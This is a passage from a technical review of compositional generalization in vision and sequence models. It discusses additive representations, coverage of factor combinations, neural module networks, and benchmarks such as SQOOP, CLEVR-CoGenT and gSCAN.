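The percentage also doesn't reflect which combinations are missing. This is clearest when a network's vectors are exactly linearly factored, meaning that the vector for "blue cube" is the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "cube".

Suppose there are four colors and four shapes, and each color appears in training with two shapes:

| | Cube | Sphere | Cone | Cylinder |
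|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | | |
| Green | | seen | seen | |
| Blue | | | seen | seen |
| Yellow | seen | | | seen |

The training set has no blue cube, but three of the combinations it does have determine the vector for one:

blue cube = blue cylinder − yellow cylinder + yellow cube.

The two cylinders cancel out, and so do the two yellows. A similar sum gives each of the other seven missing combinations.

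Suppose instead that red and green appear only as cubes and spheres, and blue and yellow only as cones and cylinders. Coverage is still 50% and each value still has two partners, but no chain of training combinations links blue to cube. One coordinate of each vector is enough to show the problem. Let red be 1, green 2, cube 10 and sphere 20, so that a red cube is 11. If we add 5 to both colors and subtract 5 from both shapes, red becomes 6 and cube becomes 5, but a red cube is still 11, and the other three sums in that block don't change either. If blue is 3, a blue cube is 13 with the original numbers and 8 with the new ones, yet both sets of numbers fit the training data equally well. The training data don't determine how much of the difference between the two blocks comes from color and how much from shape.

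A single training example of a blue cube would settle this for all eight missing combinations. It would still be possible to add 5 to every color and subtract 5 from every shape, but this would change no combination. In general, for two factors with n values each, any connected set of 2n − 1 combinations is enough, such as a full row and column. For the four-by-four grid, seven connected combinations are therefore better than eight in two separate blocks.

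Uselis and colleagues prove a version of this result. If a network's vectors are exactly additive, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent of one another, two combinations per value are enough to build a classifier that gets every other combination right. Their proof uses the connected pattern in the table above. The result fails for some other training sets with two combinations per value, such as the separate blocks. With k = 1, no two training combinations are connected, which also explains why extra images couldn't help.

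Redhardt and colleagues require the same of their tasks and call it connected support, a condition from earlier work by Schug and colleagues. Two training tasks are linked if they share a module, and these links must join all the training tasks together. Otherwise, two different hyperteachers can produce identical training data. In their experiments, perceptrons did worse on held-out tasks when the modules were split into two groups that never appeared in the same training task, or when one module never appeared in training.

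Connected support doesn't guarantee success, though. In another experiment, Redhardt and colleagues let a few modules appear in only one training combination each. The training set was still connected, but performance on held-out tasks dropped noticeably. If the vectors were exactly additive, one combination would be enough to determine the missing module. But a network that is still learning its vectors can easily store a single combination as an exception, and the researchers give much the same explanation. They also found that a few very common modules did no harm, so the drop was due to the scarcity of some modules rather than to unequal frequencies in general.

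If a network's vectors were additive, the empty cells in the LAION-400M table of nouns and adjectives would be less worrying. For 1,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives, 1,999 of the million possible pairs would be enough if they connected all the words, so a table could be 99.8% empty and still contain enough information. Words with very few partners are probably a bigger obstacle than the empty cells, which would fit with the effects of concept frequency that researchers have found in CLIP.

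### Whether networks learn additive vectors

Uselis and colleagues checked how close their trained networks came to this ideal. They measured how much of the variation in the networks' vectors a sum of color and shape vectors could explain. They also trained a new linear classifier on the same vectors, this time using examples of every combination, to see whether the information was there at all. As coverage increased, the networks went through three phases:

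| Coverage | New classifier, trained on all combinations | Additive structure | Original network on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Below 80% correct | Little | Near chance |
| About 25 to 75% | Near 100% correct | Partial | 60 to 80% correct |
| Above about 75% | Near 100% correct | Strong (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% correct on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the network's vectors contain the information needed to name the color and shape of a blue cube, but they are arranged in a way that the network's own classifier, trained without blue cubes, can't use reliably. So if a classifier trained on every combination can find this information, that is weak evidence that the network generalizes compositionally.

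Redhardt and colleagues used a stricter test. They trained a linear readout to recover the modules and their strengths from a perceptron's internal activity on the training tasks, then tested the readout on held-out tasks. In perceptrons that generalized well, the readout's R² was between 0.90 and 0.99. Across networks of different sizes, the readout and the perceptron tended to succeed or fail together. Some perceptrons failed even though their task description listed the modules, and the readout could no longer recover that list from their deeper layers.

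Neither study shows that additive or readable vectors cause generalization. Wider coverage improved both the vectors and the accuracy, and neither study changed the vectors alone.

Uselis and colleagues also tested networks that other groups had trained on large image collections. They kept the networks' weights fixed and worked only with the vectors the networks produced. In one test, they estimated a vector for each value from two combinations containing it, as in the four-by-four example, and used these estimates to classify new combinations. If the networks' vectors were perfectly additive, this method would make no mistakes. The best network was more than 90% accurate on at least one factor in every dataset, but none was perfect on all of them. CLIP did best on color, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, did best on shape, size and orientation.

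In another test, they trained small classifiers on the frozen vectors. On FunnySprites, accuracy with the larger DINO network rose from 70% at 25% coverage to 95% at 93% coverage. With CLIP it rose from 64% to 84%. All the frozen networks did better on average than ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so large-scale training helps. It is hard to tell how much of this advantage is compositional generalization, because the networks had probably already seen many of the tested combinations of ordinary colors and shapes. FunnySprites is a fairer test because its shapes are irregular, and the classifiers still needed wide coverage to do well on it.

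For image generators, there is only indirect evidence. Redhardt and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion on 27 families of prompts, which ranged from simple ones, such as an animal wearing a piece of clothing, to strange ones, such as a lion containing a bear containing an eagle. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the parts in each picture, and a picture counted as correct only if every part matched the prompt. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to recover the parts from each generator's internal activity. They avoided layers with direct access to the prompt, where the parts would have been trivial to recover.

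The generators were better at drawing the prompt families whose parts the classifiers could recover more easily. This fits the perceptron results, but it could also have a simpler cause, since unusual or crowded scenes may be harder both to represent and to draw. Nobody controlled the generators' training data, so they may have seen some of the combinations in training. The result is therefore more useful for finding where composition fails than for judging whether scaling fixes it.

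### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "data". When Uselis and colleagues scaled data without success, they added images of the same combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues' program generated fresh inputs throughout training, so each perceptron had an almost unlimited supply of examples of every training task, but perceptrons trained on too few tasks still did poorly on new ones. In both studies, a greater variety of combinations helped, and more examples of the same combinations couldn't replace it.

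The two networks' tasks also ran in opposite directions. The perceptron had to compute the combined output of parts described to it, while ResNet-50 had to identify the parts from an image of them combined. Perception is the second kind of problem, and the work of Brady and colleagues on encoders suggests that it is harder. The tasks differed somewhat less when the perceptron had only examples to learn from, because it had to infer the modules first, and it still scored 0.97. But 16 numbers generated by a short formula are much simpler than a photograph.

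It is still unclear how much of the grid a network has to see. For the perceptrons, the necessary share fell as the number of modules grew. Uselis and colleagues found strong additive structure only above about 75% coverage, but also better generalization on larger grids with the same number of partners per value. These two findings are compatible if the necessary share shrinks as the grid grows. In that case, the estimate of 750,000 combinations for six factors would be much too high. Most of the grids in the vision experiments had 14 values per factor or fewer, so these experiments can't show how far the share would fall.

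Neither study compared its networks with modular ones. They show that a monolithic network can generalize to new combinations under the right conditions, but not that it does so efficiently. Redhardt and colleagues found that a transformer needed fewer training tasks than a perceptron, so architecture can affect how many tasks a network needs.

### A harder visual test

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on operations instead of properties. Each example is a small grid of colored cells with a few objects on it, plus an instruction such as "move up, then rotate". The network has to produce the resulting grid. An instruction can combine 28 basic operations, including moving, rotating, mirroring and cropping, in any order. Sequences of five operations allow about 17 million tasks (28⁵).

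They trained three kinds of transformer and LLaDA, a language-model design that fills in hidden parts of a sequence. Each network had about a million parameters and learned from 100,000 examples. One of the transformers had features for handling grids and objects, and another could apply the same layers repeatedly, which ought to suit tasks with several steps. An answer counted only if every cell was right. The ranges below cover the four networks:

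| Test | Accuracy on familiar conditions | Accuracy on new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of operations, after training on single operations and other pairs | 16.5–81.0% | 0.0–0.1% |
| New pairs, after training on other pairs only | 17.8–79.0% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Sequences of three, after training on one and two | 29.4–84.1% | 4.0–8.3% |
| Three or four objects, after training on one or two | 93.8–99.5% | 78.9–90.1% |

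The scoring is strict, since every cell must be right, but the errors on new pairs were substantial. Networks often performed an operation from training instead of the one in the instruction, such as moving an object right when the instruction was to move it up. They did much better with extra objects, perhaps because they only had to apply the same operation in more places.

This failure is weaker evidence against scaling than it looks. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report that larger networks, longer training and more examples didn't help substantially, but their comparison doesn't show whether training on more different sequences would help, as it did in the other two studies. Small size alone is an unlikely explanation for the failure, because the standard perceptron in the hyperteacher experiments generalized almost perfectly with only about three million parameters. A more important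 difference may be that hyperteacher modules add up, whereas operations on objects happen one after another and their order can change the result.

### Variety and coverage in sequence tasks

Two studies from 2026 show in more detail which kinds of variety help. Both used transformers on sequences of words or symbols, so they apply to vision only by analogy. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appeared only as the object of a sentence in training, but as the subject in the test.

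At first the transformers got 1.7% of the test sentences right, even with 60% more training sentences of the same kinds. The researchers then added other kinds of noun phrase, such as "a big dog" and "a cat that walked", with most of the new kinds appearing as both subject and object. Accuracy rose with almost every addition and reached 69.3%. New verb tenses made no clear difference, as expected, since they don't add kinds of noun phrase. Two more kinds of phrase with invented words raised accuracy to 92.4%. The transformers never saw the tested phrases as subjects, but the added sentences gave them more and more evidence that any phrase that can be an object can also be a subject.

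Moisio and colleagues cite a similar result in vision. Del Rio and colleagues found that models trained on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple objects, handled new combinations of properties better when the training scenes had more colors. The improvement that Uselis and colleagues saw on larger grids may well be the same effect.

Adding variety can lower accuracy if the training set can't grow. Moisio and colleagues also created 120 training sets of nearly equal size for a simpler task, translating commands such as "run left twice" into actions. When there were already many verbs, adding 90 new kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy on a test verb from 93% to 76%, probably because each kind now had fewer examples. This suggests that people collecting pictures should add variety in the factor the network will have to recombine, rather than in everything at once.

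Networks can also fail completely on new combinations after training on most of the possible ones. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to apply between two and six functions in a row to a short string of letters. Each function was a random table that replaced every letter with another. With 80% of the possible sequences in training, transformers that learned only from final outputs, and so had to carry out all the steps internally, scored zero on the remaining 20%. Transformers that also learned from the intermediate results, and wrote them out, were nearly perfect.

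The transformers that learned only from final outputs seemed to do much better with more ordinary functions, such as sorting letters or picking out vowels. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to different sequences of functions that do the same thing. For example, sorting a string before finding its most frequent letter doesn't change the answer. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence was at least partly equivalent to one from training, but 4% when none was. Both kinds of transformer also got steadily worse as the positions in which each function appeared differed more between training and test, so uneven coverage can reduce accuracy even when nothing is missing from training altogether.

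In COGITAO, different sequences of operations can have the same result. For example, mirroring an object twice and then moving it up is the same as moving it up. This may be why networks that failed on almost every new pair of operations still got a few of the longer sequences right. Such equivalences are less of a concern in object recognition, since a blue cube doesn't look like any other combination of color and shape.

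## Visual question answering with hand-built modules

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a picture. Researchers have used this task to compare modular and monolithic networks directly, which the scaling experiments did not do. Most of these comparisons date from 2015 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They were unusually well controlled, however, because in many of them researchers generated the questions with a program and knew the correct way to break each one into steps.

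### From a question to a network

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, proposed assembling a new network for every question from a stock of small ones. The small networks mostly pass attention maps to one another. An attention map is a grid of numbers laid over the picture, high where there is something relevant and low elsewhere. For the question "is there a red thing left of the cube?", the system works like this:

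1. A parser, a program that analyzes grammar, reduces the question to its main parts: is, red, left and cube.
2. A module called attend[red] scans the picture and produces a map that is high on red things. Another, attend[cube], does the same for cubes.
3. The module re-attend[left] takes the cube map and shifts its high region to the left of the cube.
4. The module combine[and] merges the red map with the shifted map, keeping only the places that are high in both.
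5. The module measure[is] checks whether anything remains in the final map and answers yes or no.

The question's parse determines the layout of the modules. For "What color is the truck?", the layout is just attend[truck] followed by classify[color], which names the color of the region it receives.

All the modules start untrained and learn together from pictures, questions and answers, so this is a modular network with end-to-end training. For example, attend[red] has to learn to find red things because it isn't programmed to do so. Glasmachers warned that nothing in such training makes a module perform its intended role. Reuse encourages this somewhat here, because the same attend[red] has to work in questions about cubes, circles and other objects.

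On 244 yes-or-no questions about colored shapes, the module network was right 90.6% of the time. A standard network scored 65.3%, hardly better than always giving the more common answer (63.0%). When Andreas and colleagues removed the longest questions from training, the module network still answered 89.7% of them correctly, a rare visual test of productivity. It did much worse on human-written questions about ordinary photographs, scoring 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Adding a network that processed the question raised the modules' score to 54.8%, about one point above the standard design. One weak point was the parser, which reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to something like "are people likely?".

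### SQOOP

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, designed SQOOP to test whether module networks handle new combinations better. Each picture contains five scattered letters or digits, and each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 objects and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

The training set pairs each first object with only k others. If k is 1, the letter A might appear as the first object only in questions about A and G. That leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. The experiments used k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 18, plus a control with all 35 partners. Every training set had about a million examples, so only the number of combinations changed. The "no" pictures also keep a network from answering by checking one object. If A is not left of G, the picture still has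 something else to the right of A and something else to the left of G.

The study tested four generic models. Two were a plain convolutional network joined to a question reader and a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image locations. Neither could learn the task properly even with many partners, so their scores are weak evidence about composition. The other two were FiLM, in which the question rescales the image features at each layer, and MAC, a series of 12 units that each attend to part of the question and part of the image.

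Each modular network had three modules, one for each word. In the tree layout, the two object modules each processed the image and passed their results to the relation module. In the chain layout, each module passed its output to the next.

The tree was almost perfect at every level, including k = 1. At k = 1, FiLM averaged 65.3% accuracy and MAC 86.3%, where guessing gives 50%. MAC rose to 90.8% at k = 2 and 99.5% at k = 18. FiLM also improved with more partners, but some runs of both models still had error rates of about 2% at k = 18. With all 35 partners in training, both scored above 99%.

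The chain's results show how much layout matters. The chain had the same modules as the tree and the same assignment of words to modules, yet it scored barely above chance at k = 1 and still failed badly at k = 18. It did well when training included every question. Five chains trained at k = 1 gave answers that hardly agreed on the test questions, so they were more or less guessing. The chain did worse than the generic models, which were not modular, but a version whose modules all received the image as input roughly matched them.

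MAC's error also varied widely between runs. In 3 of 15 runs at k = 1, it was only about 0.5%, and in those runs MAC had one unit focused on each object word. Doubling the width of its units from 128 to 256 lowered the average error from 13.7% to 4.6%, but doubling it again raised the error to 8.4%. With so much variation between runs, these averages are weak evidence either way about the effect of width.

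### When the network has to find the layout

A person chose the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues next let the network choose between tree and chain, starting from a given probability of using the tree. They tried two kinds of module, Residual (in which the question word sets all the weights) and Find (in which it only rescales shared ones). These are the accuracies at k = 1:

| Starting probability of the tree | Residual modules | Find modules |
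|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.1% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Neither kind of network moved toward the tree from a 10% start. The Residual network that started at 50% stayed near 50%. Its accuracy came only from its tree half, which was right 99% of the time, while its chain half was closer to guessing. The networks probably didn't shift toward the tree because both layouts can fit the training questions, so training does little to favor the one that generalizes. A 10% start is also generous, because there were only two layouts to choose from and real questions have an enormous number of possible layouts.

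In another experiment, the tree was fixed but each module had to learn which words to attend to. Accuracy was 72.8% at k = 1, 97.2% at k = 2 and 99.8% at k = 18. Nine of the ten runs at k = 2 were almost perfect, compared with one in ten for MAC. At k = 1, the first object always predicts the second, so a module can attend to the wrong word without any penalty in training. With a second partner, the first object no longer determines the second, and this was usually enough for a network that already had the right layout to reach near-perfect accuracy.

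To handle more varied questions, *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the parser with a network that predicts the layout. This cut errors on CLEVR's rendered scenes of simple objects by nearly half compared with attention-based models. But Bahdanau and colleagues note that the method needed several thousand questions with correct layouts to start training. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) lists this dependence as one of the main limits of module networks. Later systems mostly use programs that call pretrained models instead.

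Synthetic questions with known layouts can show that a correct division of the task is enough for generalization, and that success on the training questions doesn't show which division is correct. They can't show how a system would find the layout for a natural question, such as one about people having a work day. SQOOP is also an easy test of vision because any objects can appear together in its training pictures. Only the word pairings in the test questions are new, so the network never has to recognize an unfamiliar-looking combination of objects.

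### How finely to divide the network

In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) moved the held-out combinations into the images. The images showed handwritten digits with ten identities, five colors, three sizes and three brightness levels, so the 21 attribute values formed 450 combinations. All the module networks received the correct layout.

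These networks had three stages: an image encoder, the intermediate modules that follow the layout, and a classifier that gives the answer. Each stage could have one module for all subtasks, one per group of subtasks (such as one for all colors and another for all sizes), or one per subtask (such as one for red and another for green). Earlier designs almost always had a single image encoder for all subtasks.

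One encoder per group worked best on all four types of question. One module for everything was worst, and one per subtask was in between. In some cases, accuracy differed by about 15 points between designs. Dividing only the classifier didn't help. On two of the tasks, training with ten times as many examples of the same combinations didn't raise accuracy on new combinations, so the finely divided networks didn't do worse simply because they lacked data.

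They then applied this to CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR for testing new combinations of shape and color. In training, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two shapes swap colors. Giving the best module network of the time a separate encoder for each group raised its accuracy on the swapped scenes from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar scenes from 98.0% to 94.4%. For questions that ask for an object's shape, accuracy on swapped scenes rose from 40% to 52%, which is still poor for a choice among three shapes.

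In the appendix, FiLM, which had no layout, scored higher than the single-encoder module network on 11 of 13 question types in the swapped scenes, although some of the differences were small. A correct layout had been decisive on SQOOP, where the questions were new, but in these scenes, where the objects looked new, it gave no clear advantage until the encoder was divided as well. D'Amario and colleagues also made SQOOP harder by showing only the two objects in the question, so that each object had one partner in the pictures as well as in the questions. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 84% and 88.5% for the two versions of the tree and from 84% to 66% for MAC, while FiLM's rose from 70% to 77%.

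Dividing the encoder lowered accuracy on CLOSURE, a set of seven new kinds of question about CLEVR scenes. The single-encoder network did better on all seven, by between about 5 and 23 points. The researchers suggest that more modules can be connected in more ways, so a new layout differs more from the layouts the network was trained on. The best degree of modularity may therefore depend on whether the new combinations are in the picture or in the question.

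### Tests that favor different designs

*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) compared the two approaches on photographs. The monolithic systems were transformers pretrained on images and text, such as VisualBERT and LXMERT. In the modular system, one network listed the objects in a photograph with their properties and relations, a language model translated the question into a program, and a fixed interpreter ran the program on the list. Researchers call this design neuro-symbolic. Its parts were trained separately, and it needed training questions paired with correct programs.

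There were four kinds of test. In one, the system had to answer a question about several photographs by taking them one at a time, each mixed with unrelated photographs. Another changed a few words in the question. The third held out types of question or combinations of properties, and the fourth moved a system from one dataset, GQA, to another, VQA. The table gives typical results, with accuracy before and after the change:

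| Change | Monolithic | Neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken one at a time (counting) | 55.8% → 44.6% | 49.0% → 49.0% |
| Different object named in the question | 89.1% → 73.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| "At least" becomes "less than" | 87.6% → 21.1% | 75.1% → 52.3% |
| New question type: which of two objects | 62.6% → 1.6% | 62.0% → 46.2% |
| New question type: do all of these match | 76.9% → 71.2% | 70.5% → 44.8% |
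| New dataset, open-ended questions | 81.8% → 78.7% | 60.1% → 8.3% |

The monolithic systems usually started with higher accuracy but lost more of it. VisualBERT scored 21.1%, far below chance, because it mostly kept its original answer when the new wording had reversed the correct one. But replacing "at least" with the equivalent "no less than" left VisualBERT's accuracy on counting questions unchanged and halved the neuro-symbolic system's, because its translator had not learned the phrase. The translator recovered quickly after training on up to five examples.

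On the third kind of test, the closest to compositional generalization, the neuro-symbolic system did better on five of six held-out sets. Much of this success depended on how people had designed its programs. With the program language that came with the dataset, the system scored zero on all three new question types, because the operations they required never occurred in training. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the language, reducing 33 operations to 17 that could recombine more freely. The system still scored lower on these question types than a model trained on them without pictures, which could reach roughly 50%.

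The failure on the new dataset came mostly from the connection between the parts. In a sample of 40 questions, the translator wrote a correct program for more than three-quarters, but a program might look for a "mattress" when the list of objects contained a "bed". About 80% of the programs for open-ended questions failed to find an object they needed. A monolithic network has no such list, so it can't fail in this way. The transfer test involved new photographs and vocabulary as well as new combinations, so it measures robustness more broadly.

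### The reply from generic models

Meanwhile, other researchers showed that general-purpose designs could beat specialized ones on tests meant to expose their weaknesses. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) introduced gSCAN, in which an agent on a small grid follows commands such as "walk to a red circle hesitantly". Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, trained a transformer in which the command and the grid could attend to each other. An answer counted only if the whole sequence of actions was right:

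| Held out of training | Transformer | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares named by color and shape | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Red squares as the target | 99.3% | 81.1% |
| Circles of size two called "small" | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Pushing squares of size three, which takes two pushes | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Targets to the southwest | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| "Cautiously", after a single example | 0.0% | 1.1% |
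| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.2% | 33.6% |

The transformer solved the tests that involved picking out the right object but failed when it had to produce new combinations of actions. In the "pull while spinning" test, it reached the correct target 88% of the time but then left out some of the actions. For southwest targets, it often reached the right row or the right column, but never both.

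Qiu and colleagues then wrote harder commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle". The transformer scored 94.7% on a random test set, 64.4% when red squares had not appeared in training as either object, and 49.6% when yellow squares had not been targets in training. It also scored 49.5% on targets southwest of the other object. Removing attention between the command and the grid raised this last score to 87.1%, but lowered the score for yellow squares to 10.8%. No version did well on every test. Even in this small world, the transformer needed at least 40% of the 360,000 original training examples to perform well on most tests.

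*Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (Ruis and Lake, 2022) later made progress on some of the remaining failures by using separate modules for perception and navigation and adding artificially generated training examples. Scores rose by 70 and 40 percentage points on two gSCAN tests where nobody had improved before. Because the method also relied on the extra examples, the gains can't be attributed to modularity alone.

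Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, made a similar case for generic reasoning with a model called Aloe. A separately trained network, MONet, divides each video frame into objects and represents each one as a vector. A transformer then attends to the objects from all the frames together with the words of the question. On CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, Aloe beat the best neuro-symbolic system on every type of question. On counterfactual questions, such as what would happen without the cylinder, Aloe scored 75.6% and the neuro-symbolic system scored 46.5%.

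Aloe had no hand-written rules or programs, but it did have some built-in structure, since it took object vectors as input. When Ding and colleagues replaced these vectors with ordinary image features, accuracy on counterfactual questions fell to 32.4%, below that of the neuro-symbolic system. The result supports dividing the scene into objects and using a general-purpose network to reason about them.

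CLEVRER mainly tests reasoning about events. ACRE is closer to compositional generalization, since part of it changes the visual features between training and test. A model is shown which groups of objects switch on a machine and must predict whether a new group would. When the visual features were new, Aloe scored 91.8% and a neuro-symbolic model 69.0%. In another part, where the number of times the machine lit up was new, Aloe scored 93.9% overall. But on problems that required combining indirect evidence from several pictures, it scored 71.2%, below the neuro-symbolic model's 88.4%. Aloe also made many errors on CATER, where the task is to track an object that may be hidden inside another. Its best accuracy with a moving camera was 59.7%, well above the earlier best of 38.6%.

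### Newer results on the same tests

Modular systems have continued to do well on these benchmarks. *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a neuro-symbolic system, reported the best results at the time on CLEVR-CoGenT. It also beat earlier non-symbolic methods on two of the three groups of tests in ReaSCAN, a successor to gSCAN.

But more varied training colors can also teach a plain transformer to separate shape from color. del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, built a version of the cube-and-cylinder test with 75,000 training examples. With eight colors, the transformer almost never named the shape correctly in held-out combinations. It had evidently learned to infer shape from color, and more examples of the same kind made it slightly worse. With 216 colors, accuracy rose by as much as 89 points, and even with only a quarter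 of the examples, the transformer did far better than it had with the full eight-color set.

Some of this gain may come from similarity. Among 216 colors, a shade that never appeared on a cube can be very close to one that did, depending on how the researchers divided the colors. That can't be the whole explanation, because limiting each training picture to three colors also helped, by up to 15 points, and so did randomly shifting the hues. Both changes make color a less useful clue to shape. D'Amario and colleagues had gained 12 points on shape questions by dividing the encoder, so for this kind of failure, changing the data seems to be at least as effective as changing the architecture. (CLEVR-style questions also have a newer use, in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), as a way to compare image encoders.)

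In November 2026, Willems, Sun and Schuller used SQOOP again in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* to test SyncNet, a network whose modules each take in part of the image and exchange messages without a hand-built layout. SyncNet was more accurate on new pairs than its competitors, which included FiLM and a transformer, at the three lowest numbers of partners, and it led by 5.1 points at the hardest level. A variant that directed messages differently did equally well, so Willems and colleagues attribute the benefit to the division into modules. They left out hand-built module networks because Bahdanau and colleagues had already shown that these need both the layout and the assignment of words to modules to be specified in advance.

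## Image classifiers with a separate module for each factor

A network that answers questions needs a suitable module layout for each question, and the choice of layout determined many of the results on SQOOP. Image classification avoids this complication if the task is always the same, such as naming an object's shape, size and color. A designer can then give each factor its own module and run all of them on every image. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) compared such designs with monolithic networks. The group, from IBM Research and ETH Zurich, trained more than 5,000 networks on six image datasets.

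Five of the six datasets contain computer-generated images, from flat shapes (dSprites and I-RAVEN) to rendered scenes and cars (Shapes3D, CLEVR and Cars3D). The sixth, MPI3D, contains photographs of objects on a robot arm. Each network had to predict between three and six factors, and an answer counted as correct only if every factor was right. This scoring understates how well the networks predict individual factors. A network that predicted each of six factors correctly 86% of the time would get only about 40% of the images completely right, if its errors were independent.

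### How far the test images are from the training images

Camposampiero and colleagues describe the difficulty of a test by a number they call the compositional similarity index, c. Every test image shares at least c factor values with its closest training image. Suppose objects are small or big, red or blue, and spheres or cubes, and the experimenter reserves the values "big", "blue" and "cube":

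| Index | Left out of training | What a big blue cube shares with its closest training image |
|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | Nothing | All three values |
| c = 2 | Only big blue cubes | Two values (for example, with a small blue cube) |
| c = 1 | Every object with at least two reserved values | One value (for example, with a big red sphere) |
| c = 0 | Every object with any reserved value | None |

The test is in-distribution at c = 3 and requires extrapolation at c = 0. Both c = 2 and c = 1 test compositional generalization. At c = 2, a network that has learned "big cube" as a single pattern could still recognize a big blue cube, because it has seen big red cubes. At c = 1, the network has never seen a big cube of any color, so to recognize one it must have learned size and shape separately.

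The training images at c = 1 do contain enough information for a network with additive vectors:

big blue cube = big red sphere + small blue sphere + small red cube − 2 × small red sphere.

A network that fails here therefore either hasn't learned additive vectors or can't use them. The training set has no gap like the one between the two separate blocks of colors and shapes.

In the real datasets, most factors have more than two values, and Camposampiero and colleagues reserved a range of each factor's values. They adjusted the ranges to keep about 60% of the images in training at every level. Uselis and colleagues had found that accuracy rose with combination coverage. In Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments, coverage stays about the same while c changes, so any effect of c must come from which combinations are missing.

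The level of composition, c, can greatly affect the score. On dSprites, ResNet-101 (a deeper version of ResNet-50) scored 21% at c = 1 and 97% at c = 2, so two research groups could use the same pictures and the same network and correctly report very different results. This has been a problem in the field. Schott and colleagues removed only a corner of the grid, the easiest version of the test, while Montero and colleagues kept pairs of values apart, the hardest version. The number of factors also matters, since c = 2 is the easiest level with three factors but close to the hardest with six.

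Two studies with the same c still aren't fully comparable. Camposampiero and colleagues got much better results on MPI3D than Schott and colleagues did, and couldn't identify the cause. The two groups prepared the images differently, used different networks and set different tasks. One group had its networks choose among labels, and the other had them predict numbers.

### Accuracy by level and type of network

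The results on CLEVR show the general pattern. The networks had to name an object's shape, size, material and color. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, Swin is a vision transformer, and the pretrained networks had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs:

| Network | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0% | 36% | 48% | 86% |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 0% | 15% | 41% | 45% |
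| DenseNet-121 | 0% | 26% | 50% | 88% |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained | 0% | 4% | 27% | 44% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0% | 23% | 37% | 86% |
| Swin-Base | 0% | 11% | 30% | 71% |
| Separate network for each factor | 0% | 54% | 79% | 95% |

All of these networks scored close to 100% on new images of familiar combinations. A simple multilayer perceptron did worst overall and failed to learn CLEVR at all.

Every network scored about 0% at c = 0 on all six datasets. This result is less informative than it looks, because a score near zero was almost certain. A classifier has one output for each value, and if no training image is blue, training only pushes the "blue" output down. Every test image at this level has at least one value that never appeared in training, and one wrong factor makes the whole answer wrong. Schott and colleagues' extrapolation test, in which networks predicted numbers, was fairer.

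Accuracy doesn't always rise with c. On MPI3D, ResNet-101 scored 90% at c = 3, 60% at c = 4 and 89% at c = 5, and nearly all the other networks also dipped at c = 4. To keep the training share constant, Camposampiero and colleagues had to reserve different values at each level, and some values are probably harder to recombine than others. The index is therefore useful for spotting when studies may not be comparable, but it doesn't fully measure difficulty.

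Some pairs of factors are also harder than others. In separate experiments with more than 3,600 networks, the group held out combinations of only two factors at a time. Networks struggled with shape and size in every dataset that had both. On dSprites, where three shapes and six sizes make 18 combinations, the group left about 10% of them out of training. Most monolithic networks then scored exactly 0% on the missing combinations, and none averaged above 18%. These scores are very low given that training covered about 90% of the combinations, but the grid was tiny, and Uselis and colleagues had already found that networks generalize worse on smaller grids.

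At c = 1, the group compared three networks with and without pretraining on six datasets, and the pretrained version scored lower in all 18 comparisons. Brady and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on new pairings of animals and backgrounds. One likely reason is that their pictures were photorealistic, whereas features learned from photographs may be of little use for classifying a small gray triangle. On Cars3D, the pretrained networks also did much worse on familiar combinations, so they had not adapted well to the pictures. The experiment included no network trained on a web-scale collection, so it is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

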